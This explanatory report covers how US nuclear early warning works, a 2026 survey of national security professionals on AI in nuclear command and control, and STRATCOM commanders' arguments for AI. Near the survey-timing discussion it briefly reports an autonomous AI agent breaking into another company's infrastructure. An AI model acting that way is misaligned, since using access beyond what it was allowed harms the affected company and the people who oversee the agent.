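# What policymakers and military officers think about using AI in nuclear threat assessment

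## What nuclear threat assessment involves and which parts AI could take over

Nuclear threat assessment means judging whether an adversary has launched a nuclear attack or is preparing one, who that adversary is, how many weapons are coming and where they will land. In the United States, crews keep watch around the clock using satellites, radars and software. The assessment ends with a briefing to the president, the only person who can order the use of nuclear weapons. This work is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, cites estimates that there are more than 200 of these systems.

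Nuclear threat assessment has used computers for decades. In the 1950s the SAGE air defence network used them to turn radar data into tracks, and by the 1970s warning satellites automatically distinguished missile exhaust from background heat, as Hays (2026) recounts in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. The newer question is whether and how to use software that learns from examples or generates text. Officials and officers largely agree that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They disagree about how much of the warning and assessment before that decision machines should do. "AI in early warning" can mean anything from cleaning up a radar picture to advising a president that an attack is real.

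### Tactical and strategic warning

Tactical warning is notice that missiles are in the air. It comes from instruments, which might detect a plume of exhaust rising over a missile field, and it leaves leaders minutes to respond. Strategic warning is notice that an adversary may be preparing to attack, which analysts infer from intelligence over hours, days or weeks. Hays describes a scenario that starts with only strategic warning. Diplomacy between NATO and Russia has collapsed, Russia has dispersed its mobile missiles and raised the alert level of its strategic forces, and intruders are probing NATO's command networks, but no one has launched a missile.

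Official usage is looser than this. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces, has missile threat assessment among its missions (Congressional Research Service, 2026). STRATCOM's 2011 instruction on missile warning defines strategic warning as notice, whether minutes or days ahead, that hostilities "may be imminent". The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained the instruction under freedom-of-information law. Its director, Peter Hayes, objects in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) that the definition combines two concepts with different timelines. Saltini and colleagues use "strategic warning" to mean the satellites and radars themselves.

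This loose terminology matters when discussing AI because an official who wants AI in "strategic warning" may mean software that sorts radar returns or software that infers what a foreign leader is planning. *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* (Hensley, Caviness and colleagues, 2015) argued that homeland defence needs one integrated capability to combine the two kinds of warning.

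### A ladder of delegation

It helps to rank the tasks by how much judgement passes from people to the machine.

| Rung | What the machine delivers | What it leaves to a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter data | Fewer sensor returns to look at | Judging everything that gets through |
| Classify an event | A label, such as a missile type | Whether to believe the label |
| Fuse sources | One picture from many sensors and reports | Whether the picture shows a real attack |
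| Estimate intent | A reading of what the adversary is doing and why | Whether to accept that reading |
| Recommend a response | Options, perhaps in order of preference | The choice |
| Act | An alert or an order, already sent | At most, stopping it |

Height on the ladder is only a rough guide to danger. Software that automatically alerts a duty crew is on the top rung because it takes an action, though a minor one. Software near the bottom could do far more harm if it mislabeled a space launch as an attack.

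### From a heat signature to a confirmed warning

Hayes's analysis is the fullest public guide to the US warning chain, though newer orders may have replaced the 111-page instruction and the equipment has certainly changed. STRATCOM calls the chain's three stages detection, discrimination and notification.

When a missile leaves a silo in Russia, infrared satellites, chiefly the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), detect the heat of its engine. They also detect the aurora, solar glare and jet afterburners, so the first job is to filter these out. Software has done this for decades. Machine learning could do it better because it can find patterns that nobody wrote down as a rule. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that software could also spot odd patterns in a sensor's own readings and tell the crew that the instrument is faulty.

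STRATCOM's instruction treats the rate of mistaken reports as adjustable but states that the potential for them "can never be eliminated". The same satellites serve two warning systems whose filters are set differently. Commanders in a war theatre, facing short-range missiles that arrive quickly, accept more false reports in exchange for speed. The strategic system, which serves the president, has to be close to error-free. A better filter improves the trade-off between missed launches and false alarms, but someone still has to choose the balance between them long before any launch.

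The next job is to identify the object and work out where it is going. A full-quality fix needs two satellites watching the same plume from different angles, which gives the missile's position in three dimensions. Software then calculates the trajectory, the likely point of impact and the time remaining. AI has a well-defined task here. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Software could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Mislabelling a missile is serious because its type prompts particular actions further up the chain. The theatre crews' rules list mistyping as a separate reporting error, alongside false reports, missed launches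 and double reports of one event.

In the theatre system, peacetime rules require an operator to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a message. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may drop the second action. For detection in general, the instruction's wording allows "the sensor system and or operator" to release a notification, so a machine could raise the first alarm by itself.

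After satellites detect a missile's burning engine, radars can detect the missile itself once it has climbed above their horizon. Dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, so that whatever fools one is unlikely to fool the other. For example, sunlight glinting off cloud can fool a satellite but gives no radar echo. The American radars used for this are in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, North Dakota, Greenland and England, and most face the northern routes that missiles from Russia would take. Hays points out that the closure of south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia has left the country more exposed from that direction. A missile on a southern path might therefore reach its target with less radar confirmation, or none. In the 2011 instruction, even a "green" rating for a type of sensor means only that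 it covers at least three quarters of the threat area.

Public accounts differ on when a second sensor must confirm a threat. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only after two independent systems have detected the threat. Hays thinks SBIRS indications alone might be enough to wake the president. Dual phenomenology seems to govern commanders' confidence in a warning more firmly than it governs when officials are first alerted.

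Combining all this into one picture is the task that AI's advocates mention most. Much of it is already automated. The SBIRS control station gives commanders a single report on missile activity, and it cut the staff needed to run such a system by 58 percent, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared Systems (SBIRS) Mission Control Station (MCS)*. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced plans to go further, with technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

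Two sensors protect against error because they are independent, so a single model that processes both data streams before anyone sees them could reintroduce a common point of failure. Hays asks that fusion software preserve the corroboration between independent sensors, and warns that automated speed could bypass the second sensor altogether. A tidy fused picture would also reinforce the expectation of "unambiguous" information, which STRATCOM's instruction repeatedly demands. Hayes calls a system built on that expectation "likely often misleading if not delusional".

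People then decide whether to believe the sensor data. Willoughby's *Cheyenne Mountain Systems Center* reports that the data first comes together at the Cheyenne Mountain complex in Colorado, where the systems staff relay it to decision-makers but make no decisions from it themselves. Others under the same mountain judge the data, including a joint American and Canadian crew on duty day and night, according to U.S. Space Forces - Space's *Missile Warning Center*. In Stars and Stripes' *Atop the world*, Major Chris Castle, operations officer at the early-warning radar in Greenland, said that the radar computes where the object came from and where it is heading, and then "people will determine if we're under attack."

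The people at Cheyenne Mountain know things that the sensors do not measure, such as which launches other countries have announced or whether a particular radar has been malfunctioning all week. They can also check with the sensor sites. In 1985, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, the command director at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, would contact sites around the world as soon as launch data came in. NORAD's commander is formally responsible for validating an attack on North America. STRATCOM makes the assessment if the responsible command cannot.

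These crews' workload explains much of the interest in AI. Crews at the satellite control base in Colorado detect between six and 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, according to a figure Hayes cites, and recent wars have produced hundreds in a day. Nearly all of these missiles have nothing to do with a nuclear attack on the United States, but crews must still deal with each one.

### From a confirmed warning to the president

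Once the crews believe the warning, they estimate the attack's size and targets, because one missile aimed at a remote base calls for a different response than two hundred aimed at silos, submarine ports and Washington. Saltini and colleagues describe software that calculates where and when each weapon will hit and checks the tracks against intelligence databases, while analysts verify the results. The estimate keeps changing as the attack unfolds. If warheads begin to explode, the 2011 instruction requires a separate assessment of every detonation, even after commanders have judged that an attack is in progress.

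Officers pass the estimate up the chain of command through a series of secure conference calls. In Hays's account, participants use the first calls to assess the warning data. If the evidence grows stronger, they hold a missile attack conference to confirm the details of the launch and review the validated options, then oversee the sending of orders in a last set of calls. The calls link the president and the defence secretary with the Pentagon's command centre, STRATCOM and others. Very few events get past the early calls. Hayes cites Cold War figures from the late 1970s and early 1980s, when routine conferences more than doubled in number and only six events led to a full threat assessment conference.

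At this stage, the question is what the adversary intends. Software can establish that forty missiles are flying towards North Dakota, but infrared data cannot show whether they are the opening of a general war, a limited strike meant to force a negotiation or an unauthorised launch. Agahi similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to call one a genuine threat. Strategic warning faces this difficulty from the start, because a state may move troops and disperse missiles either as a bluff or to prepare an attack. Proposals for AI at this stage include tools that simulate an adversary's reactions in close to real time. Hays describes them as a possibility, with no evidence that any are now used in nuclear assessment.

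Saltini and colleagues list software already used at STRATCOM and NORAD to present leaders with response options and their consequences when time is short. This software draws on plans that people wrote beforehand, whereas AI could generate and rank new options during the crisis. Far more of the advice the president receives would then depend on the machine's judgement. The president also has to choose when to act. The United States does not disclose whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first detonations or ride out the attack. Launching on warning relies most on the assessment, because no explosion has yet confirmed the attack.

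People still take the most important actions. The president gives the order to use nuclear weapons and authenticates it with a code, software helps compose the message to the forces, and crews of at least two people carry out the order.

### Classifiers and language models

People in this debate use "AI" to mean two different kinds of software. One is the classifier, which answers a question fixed in advance. Northrop Grumman's program, for example, uses a few measurements to determine whether an object is probably a missile. Engineers can test such a program on recorded launches and count its mistakes, and commanders can decide how confident it must be before it raises an alarm.

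A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from enormous quantities of text to generate text of its own. If an officer asked one whether Russia was preparing to attack, it would write several paragraphs, choosing which evidence to mention, what to put first and how much confidence to express. No single error rate can measure all of these choices, and a tired reader can miss an unsupported step in the reasoning when the writing is fluent.

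The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of some thirty people from government, universities, think tanks and funders. Participants placed early warning among the lower-stakes uses, with older, rule-based software in mind. They saw more risk in generative AI, which they feared could produce wrong results or sway human judgement. They considered planning, targeting and decision support riskier than early warning, and singled out predicting an adversary's behaviour as a risky use. The workshop was not a representative survey, but its participants included officials from the executive branch and Congress.

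Their concerns went beyond the type of model. They worried less about outputs that people could check without time pressure, and about tasks with real data and clear measures of success. By that standard, a language model that summarises last month's intelligence for an analyst who has time to check it is less alarming than a neural-network classifier that nobody can explain and that gives its result ten minutes before impact. Consistent with this, Hays puts automated threat assessment in his highest risk category when it and the launch decision rely on opaque or unverified models that shorten the time people have to decide.

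### What "human in the loop" covers

In the strict sense, a human in the loop is a person without whose approval the system cannot act. The double press of the release button in the theatre warning system is an example. American promises are broader and vaguer. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, promised the Senate that a human would stay in the loop wherever a step was "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to threat assessment. Congress used narrower language in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The passage that Hays quotes warns against AI compromising nuclear safeguards, and it names the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities and the need for positive human action in carrying out an order, but not warning or assessment.

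Cotton's promise doesn't specify what the human must do. A crew member who approves a warning is in the loop for that warning, but has no say over signals that a filter discarded before they reached the screen. An officer who approves a fused picture without seeing the separate satellite and radar data has checked less than the officer of 1985 who phoned the radar site. People under pressure may also accept a machine's output without questioning it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop noted that four of the five major nuclear powers had endorsed human control of nuclear decisions, but that there is no agreed account of what this means in practice.

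### What is public and what is secret

The firmest public statement about current use, from the same workshop, is that the United States uses rule-based AI to combine data from several command centres for tactical warning. Participants thought the US was probably also exploring machine learning, but could not tell whether it was considering generative AI. Hays wrote in January 2026 that Washington had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that later that year Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems. It lists these as separate modernisation efforts, so it does not establish that the AI is going into the warning systems.

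Saltini and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion, that the integration of cutting-edge AI is "highly likely" to be under way already. They base this on STRATCOM's stated priorities and on agreements that gave the nuclear weapons laboratories access to OpenAI's models and had the government evaluate Anthropic's. Those agreements show that people with security clearances are testing language models on nuclear questions, but they are weak evidence about what runs inside Cheyenne Mountain. Saltini and colleagues openly say that they inferred and "connected the dots" where the record is secret. Much of NC3 is also too old to run modern AI in operations, according to the workshop's participants, although training, war games and intelligence work around it could adopt AI sooner.

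The details that would settle the argument are secret. The rules for certifying a system for nuclear command are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what standard a machine-learning program would have to meet before crews relied on it. Hays adds that new satellite networks that may feed NC3 are being launched faster than anyone can work out how to certify them. STRATCOM grades its theatre warning reports against ten measures of effectiveness, but censors blacked out all ten. There are also no current public figures for how many events crews detect and dismiss each day, so outsiders cannot tell how good the present system is or how much better an AI would have to be.

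Even less is public about other countries. Russia, like the United States, must modernise a vast Cold War-era network without ever switching it off. China has a simpler system with less old hardware to work around, which Saltini and colleagues expect will let it adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan have smaller, more centralised systems close to their capitals, so the loss of a single site could matter more.

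## How national security professionals answer when surveyed

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published a survey of 111 American national security professionals, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Its authors knew of no earlier public data on what this community believes about AI. Speeches, testimony and articles show only the views of officials who chose to speak.

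Of the 111 respondents, 87 percent serve or have served in the US government. The median length of service was ten years, and nearly a quarter had served 20 or more. Among those with government experience, 47 percent had worked in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. The group includes former under secretaries and retired generals. IST collected answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, mostly online, though 16 people answered in interviews. Everyone answered the questions about AI in general and about warfare, and 42 people also answered the optional section on nuclear weapons.

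IST published pooled results only, so the survey cannot show whether military officers are keener on AI than civilian policymakers, or whether serving officials differ from retired ones. The answers that bear most on nuclear warning were these:

| What IST asked, in paraphrase | Who answered | Main answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which red lines on AI would you propose? | Full sample | Humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons: 96%. AI does not autonomously control NC3: 89% |
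| Which national security functions could benefit most from AI? | Full sample | Cybersecurity and defence capabilities: 78%. Intelligence analysis and early warning: 73% |
| How do you view integrating current and near-term AI into NC3? | Nuclear group | Concerning: 50% (29% very, 21% somewhat). Neutral or mixed: 29%. Positive: 21% |
| Which AI-related risks to nuclear weapons systems are in your top three? | Nuclear group | Erroneous AI-assisted warning or recommendations: 62%. Automation bias under time pressure: 62%. Limited transparency: 52% |

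### Agreement about the launch decision

For the first question, IST listed possible red lines and asked which respondents would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm. If everyone answered, 107 people chose the one on nuclear use and 99 the one on NC3. The next most popular, barring AI from starting military actions that could trigger escalation between states, was well behind at 70 percent. Only 56 percent would rule out lethal autonomy without human authorisation, which suggests that many respondents object to autonomy in nuclear weapons but not in all military uses.

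The two nuclear red lines would not restrict most warning work. A program that combines radar and satellite data and passes the picture to a crew does not control anything autonomously, so a respondent could choose both red lines and still want it installed. The remaining 4 percent should not be counted as supporters of letting machines launch nuclear weapons, because a respondent might skip an item for many reasons, including thinking it too obvious to need a rule.

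The Senate Armed Services Committee has made much the same distinction. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that in July 2026 it approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting too.

### Division over AI in NC3

On the third question, 21 people found AI in NC3 concerning, 12 were neutral or had mixed views, and nine were positive. Twelve of those 21 gave the most negative answer, that the risks clearly outweigh the benefits.

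The question treats NC3 as one thing, although it covers some 200 systems. A respondent who would welcome a better filter for infrared data but dreads a language model briefing the president could reasonably answer "neutral or mixed". When IST asked the same group how far they would trust current AI with particular NC3 functions, the answers varied by function. Trust was limited to protective functions and was very low for command authority. Almost nobody thought the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

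The ranking of risks bears more directly on threat assessment, but IST describes the joint top risk inconsistently. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call it erroneous or ambiguous AI-assisted "strategic warning" in one place and erroneous or ambiguous AI-assisted "recommendations" in another. A false warning that Russia is preparing to attack is a different failure from bad advice about how to respond. The 62 percent figure therefore shows that respondents fear wrong output from AI, but not whether they fear it more in warnings or in recommendations.

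The three leading risks could easily occur together in one accident. The software produces a false warning, the officer on duty cannot see how it reached that conclusion, and with minutes left the officer accepts it. Experiments on officers' trust in AI could test whether officers would accept such a warning. Respondents ranked sabotage lower. Seventy-six percent thought AI would affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, and 12 percent expected no significant change.

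### What respondents wrote

The written answers explain some of the split. Respondents thought they might come to trust deterministic software, whose steps a person can trace, but several said they could not trust generative AI. One complained that language models are "not actually producing answers on the basis of evidence", so a user has to check everything. Another pointed out that operators under extreme time pressure could not independently confirm an AI-generated input before a nuclear decision. This objection also applies to opaque classifiers.

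Respondents most feared an accidental nuclear war, in which a false warning or a misreading during a crisis speeds up decisions until someone uses a nuclear weapon without having meant to start a war. Some traced the danger to bad or spoofed data. One feared "making AI a single point of failure in warning". Hays has the same worry about fusion software. Others blamed the people using the system, including leaders who might put too much trust in AI's predictions of how an adversary will respond.

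Respondents also worried that weaker nuclear states might add AI to a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if the country's leadership is destroyed. A state has a reason to build one if it fears losing its leaders and weapons in a first strike. Respondents feared that a dead hand with AI would malfunction, a risk that better American software would do little to reduce.

When IST asked for AI's most significant benefit in the nuclear field, better information was prominent in the answers. Respondents mentioned verifying arms control agreements, monitoring nuclear tests, stronger warning and a lower risk of miscalculation between nuclear powers. Warning was therefore among both the group's main hopes and its main fears. Some respondents would limit AI's role in decisions, while others wanted the national laboratories to build up their AI capability to "enhance all activities".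 A common middle position was to test AI thoroughly and begin with low-risk functions.

These answers show the range of opinions better than how common each one is. In the nuclear section, IST uses words such as "several" instead of counts, so a striking remark may represent the view of one person or fifteen. IST used language models to help identify themes, which researchers then checked by reading the full text.

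### Why 73 percent can favour AI in early warning

The full sample's answers appear at first to contradict the nuclear group's. Nearly three quarters of the full sample listed "intelligence analysis and early warning" among the functions that could benefit most from AI, while half the nuclear group found AI in NC3 concerning.

Much of the conflict disappears when the two questions are compared. The 73 percent chose a single option that combines intelligence analysis with early warning and does not mention nuclear weapons. Early warning could mean warning of a cyberattack, a pandemic or an invasion. IST's own press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), shortens the option to "intelligence analysis", and the written answers about intelligence suggest that most respondents had this half in mind. In those answers, the large majority praised AI's ability to process more data than any staff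 could read, and one respondent wrote that "an analyst today drowns in volume". Only a moderate number stressed indications and warning, and they mostly described strategic warning, which leaves time to check the result.

The two questions also call for different judgements. The first is about where AI could help most, leaving aside the risks, while the second is about the balance of risks and benefits in a system where an error could kill millions. A former intelligence officer could choose early warning on the first and "very concerning" on the second without contradicting herself.

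How many people did so is unknown. About 81 of the 111 respondents chose the intelligence and warning option and 30 did not, so anywhere from none to all of the 21 people concerned about AI in NC3 could have chosen it. At least 12 of the 42 people in the nuclear group must have chosen it, because only 30 respondents did not. A table comparing each person's two answers would show the exact number, and IST has invited outside researchers to collaborate on further analysis of the data.

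### How much weight the numbers can bear

With 42 respondents, each person accounts for about 2.4 percentage points. If one concerned respondent had chosen "neutral" instead, the share who were concerned would have fallen from half to 48 percent. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and this sample was not random. The direction of opinion is more reliable than the exact figure, since six people would have had to switch from concerned to positive to produce a tie. Some questions had fewer answers. For instance, the 72 percent who backed confidence-building measures on AI cannot be a share of 42 people, because no whole number of them gives that figure.

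The nuclear group was also self-selected. People who volunteer for extra questions on nuclear weapons may know more about NC3 than their colleagues or worry about it more, and the results cannot separate the two. IST's press release calls the 42 "nuclear and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) experts", while the full report describes them as mostly defence and CBRN experts. The report's description is safer, because only 15 percent of the whole sample, at most 17 people, claimed CBRN expertise, so most of the nuclear group must have come from other fields. Some of those in the defence category, which includes command and control, may know warning systems very well, but there is no published count of how many have worked with one.

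Recruitment probably skewed the full sample as well. IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others and offered $150 for a completed survey. It acknowledges that this probably brought in too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue. About 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, which helped them give informed answers but made them unrepresentative of the officers who run a missile warning centre. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have favoured those listed first. Participants who answered in interviews may also have given more socially acceptable answers than they would have given alone.

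The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, funded the survey and partnered with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) on the wider project. In October 2025 the funder published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely. In IST's press release, Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the funder's work on AI and national security, said the survey should be "a wake up call for policymakers". He also recommended policies at the launch event, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026). The authors state that they alone are responsible for the analysis.

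A sponsor can influence a survey's results by choosing the questions and whom to invite. *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* explains that the project set out to study a catastrophic loss of control over AI, so the prominence of catastrophe in the results is unsurprising. But the respondents do not seem to have been chosen for one-sided views on AI. Only 2 percent saw no significant opportunity for AI to make the US military more effective. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 29 percent leaned towards speed, 32 percent leaned towards safety, and 38 percent preferred a balance.

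The funding matters more when comparing sources. The same institute paid for the Federation of American Scientists' workshop in February 2025, where participants were also more comfortable with rule-based software than with generative AI. The two groups may agree because the distinction is sound, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the projects had separate funders.

The survey's timing probably had the opposite effect, since the same people might be warier if asked today. Fieldwork began shortly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a powerful AI model, and ended just before OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into another company's infrastructure. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, said she was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results.

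### Surveys outside the United States

The survey report warns that its findings probably do not represent views in other countries, and there is little comparable data. The closest match is a poll by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), whose members include former heads of government, ambassadors, military leaders and scholars. APLN (2026) sent questions to about 150 members between January and March 2026 and received 46 valid responses from at least 15 countries. Seventy percent rated the effect of AI in military decision-making as negative, including 26 percent who rated it very negative. This appears more negative than the view of IST's nuclear group, but APLN asked about all military decisions rather than warning specifically.

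Cyberattacks alarmed these respondents more than AI did. Ninety-one percent rated the effect of cyber capabilities aimed at nuclear command and control as negative, including 52 percent who rated it very negative. IST's nuclear group ranked sabotage below flawed machine judgement, but it was comparing only AI-related risks, so the two results can both be right. APLN calls its poll of 46 people, only two of them generals, an "informed barometer" of elite opinion and does not claim that it is representative.

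Other projects have consulted experts without polling them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, interviewed 32 experts for a study of AI and nuclear security. NTI (2025) began from its advisers' concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but not enough, because new technology can corrupt the information that person relies on. The 96 percent figure does not address this concern. For *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France compared assessments of AI in NC3 in confidential dialogues. Such dialogues can bring out arguments, but they do not measure how common each view is among officials. There appears to be no public survey of serving Russian or Chinese officials on the subject.

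Ordinary citizens are easier to reach than officials, and for *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 of them in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and human control. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Contrary to one of the researchers' predictions, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they regarded it as a strategic necessity. If officials reason the same way, some of the 21 who found AI in NC3 concerning may still want the United States to build it.

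## Commanders who want AI to help with warning

The last two heads of STRATCOM have both argued publicly for AI, although IST's pooled results do not show what officers in particular think. General Anthony Cotton, who took command in December 2022, wanted it mainly to sort intelligence and speed up planning. Admiral Richard Correll, who was his deputy for three years before succeeding him, also expects it to detect signs of danger before human analysts do. Both insist that people must still make the key decisions.

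### What Cotton asked for

In August 2024 Cotton told reporters that AI could help people analyse large amounts of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data, according to The Washington Times (2024). He made a fuller case that October to people who build and run the military's intelligence networks. In his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) said STRATCOM was developing "human-led decision support tools" that used AI to help leaders respond to complex situations when time was short, but he did not describe the tools.

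Cotton also described problems with the data that AI systems would need. Staff still entered information by hand, agencies treated data as their own property, and systems stored it in incompatible formats. New software also waited a long time for "authority to operate", the security approval required to run on a military network. He warned that leaders might get contradictory or incomplete information.

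In November 2024, Cotton gave an example at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. If the president told him what he wanted done, Cotton said, he would rather promise options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes the exchange. Cotton also wanted AI to help him get through surveillance reports and track the status of his own forces.

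At the same event, Cotton said that a STRATCOM team analysed the risk that deterrence would fail, and that he took the results to the defence secretary in person every week, according to the transcript, CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024). This work is close to strategic warning. If AI tools sorted the team's intelligence, they would influence what the secretary heard, even though they would not be part of the missile warning system.

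### What Correll added

Correll went further at the same annual intelligence conference in August 2026, saying that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst spotted them, which would give the intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders. He also wanted decision-support and wargaming tools that could model missions quickly. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports him saying that the first nation to use AI fully and responsibly, from sensing to command and control, would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage."

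In the speech, the STRATCOM chief also warned that adversaries could use AI to improve cyberattacks, produce convincing disinformation at scale and support targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026). Commanders would then have less time to decide and more reason to doubt their information.

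Correll's main complaint about American technology was that too little of it reaches the forces. He told STRATCOM's symposium the same month that integration, not innovation alone, would determine military success, and that current decisions about modernisation would have to serve for 50 to 70 years, Salem reported. At the intelligence conference he said that demonstrations should become capabilities "a commander refuses to deploy without." Commanders would depend on a tool that met this standard, which would give an adversary good reason to attack it first. They would therefore need to practise working without it.

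### What the Air Force and Space Force want

Officers from these two services described more specific uses on a panel at the Air & Space Forces Association's 2025 Warfare Symposium, which TWZ attended. Major General Ty Neuman was in charge of plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. He wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure path for an order from the president to the forces. He said that future networks would send signals "in 100 different directions" and that a human operator could not tell which paths an enemy had compromised.

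Colonel Ryan Rose, who worked on military communications and navigation at the Space Force's Space Systems Command, suggested using AI to predict equipment failures and plan upgrades. She also thought trends in cybersecurity data or adversaries' activity could be useful to decision-makers. Cotton had explained at CSIS that maintenance matters so much because a weapon system from the 1960s, like a car of that age, cannot diagnose its own faults, so its maintainers have to.

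These uses differ in how directly they affect threat assessment:

| Proposed use of AI | Who proposed it | Effect on threat assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag early signs of change in intelligence | Correll | Direct: it shapes strategic warning |
| Sort surveillance and reconnaissance data | Cotton | Direct: it affects what analysts read first |
| Prepare options for the president | Cotton | Follows the assessment, but affects how leaders act on it |
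| Spot trends in cyber defence and adversary activity | Rose | Partly direct: it could reveal tampering or preparations |
| Predict equipment failures | Rose | Indirect: it could keep sensors and links working |
| Route orders to the forces | Neuman | None: the president has already decided |

The officers' priorities largely reflect their jobs. Global Strike Command has to get orders to bomber and missile crews, so Neuman talked about routing messages. Rose's organisation acquires and maintains equipment. The Navy supplies about a third of nuclear command and control systems but had no officer on the panel.

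None of the remarks that TWZ quoted were about judging whether a missile launch is an attack. One reason may be that the Pentagon splits missile warning between two commands. Space Command has taken over the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that combines their data, as senators noted in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. STRATCOM is still responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system, and Correll promised to oversee its certification and end-to-end testing. If AI is used in missile warning, STRATCOM's commander will therefore have to vouch for software that another command operates.

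### The argument step by step

The commanders argue first that there is too much data to use without AI. Cotton said at CSIS that terabytes of it "would otherwise hit the floor". This is the best-supported part of their case, given how many launches the warning crews already handle. But Cotton's own account suggests that much of the problem comes from incompatible formats and agencies that do not share data. Nearly two years later, Correll was still complaining that individual agencies and commands kept intelligence to themselves. AI cannot analyse data it never receives, so the Pentagon would have to fix the sharing first, and this would help crews even if they never used AI.

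Second, new weapons and more adversaries are straining a system built for the Cold War. Correll told senators at his confirmation hearing in October 2025 that novel missiles "challenge our threat detection" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Consider the Nomination of*, 2025). At the same hearing, Senator Jack Reed pointed to Chinese hypersonic weapons that can follow unpredictable paths, making it harder to predict early where they will land. Senator Roger Wicker later said that China had flown a missile able to drop nuclear warheads from orbit with "virtually no warning". Such a weapon can avoid the northern routes that most American warning radars face. Having more adversaries to watch adds to the work, and Correll raised the possibility in his written answers that several might coordinate their aggression.

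To address this problem, Correll proposed adding "non-traditional" sensors to the established warning network, which he wrote would make warnings more accurate. More sensors produce more data, which strengthens the case for software that can combine it. Correll did not make this argument in his written answers on missile warning, which do not mention AI. If no radar covers a missile's path, better software also cannot supply the second detection that commanders want.

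Commanders also cite competition as a reason to use AI. "If we don't think about AI", Neuman said, "then we're going to lose". Cotton said that the United States was ahead of its adversaries and had to extend its lead. This argument makes sense for warfare in general but applies less well to warning. A more accurate Russian warning system would not make American crews any worse at detecting a launch, and it might make Moscow less likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack. The argument is stronger when an adversary uses AI to attack faster or to corrupt American data, but even then, better-protected networks might help more than faster analysis.

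Cotton also argued that technological superiority deters adversaries from attacking by making their calculations less certain. He gave no example of an adversary that had reacted this way, and uncertainty about an opponent's warning system could also frighten a government into acting early.

The last step in the argument is that better and faster information gives a president better choices. How much it helps depends on when AI would save time. Cotton's example, in which hours of planning shrink to minutes, fits a crisis that is still developing but not an attack already under way, because an intercontinental missile arrives within half an hour. Correll's flags would come even earlier in a crisis, perhaps days or weeks before a launch, when analysts have time to check them.

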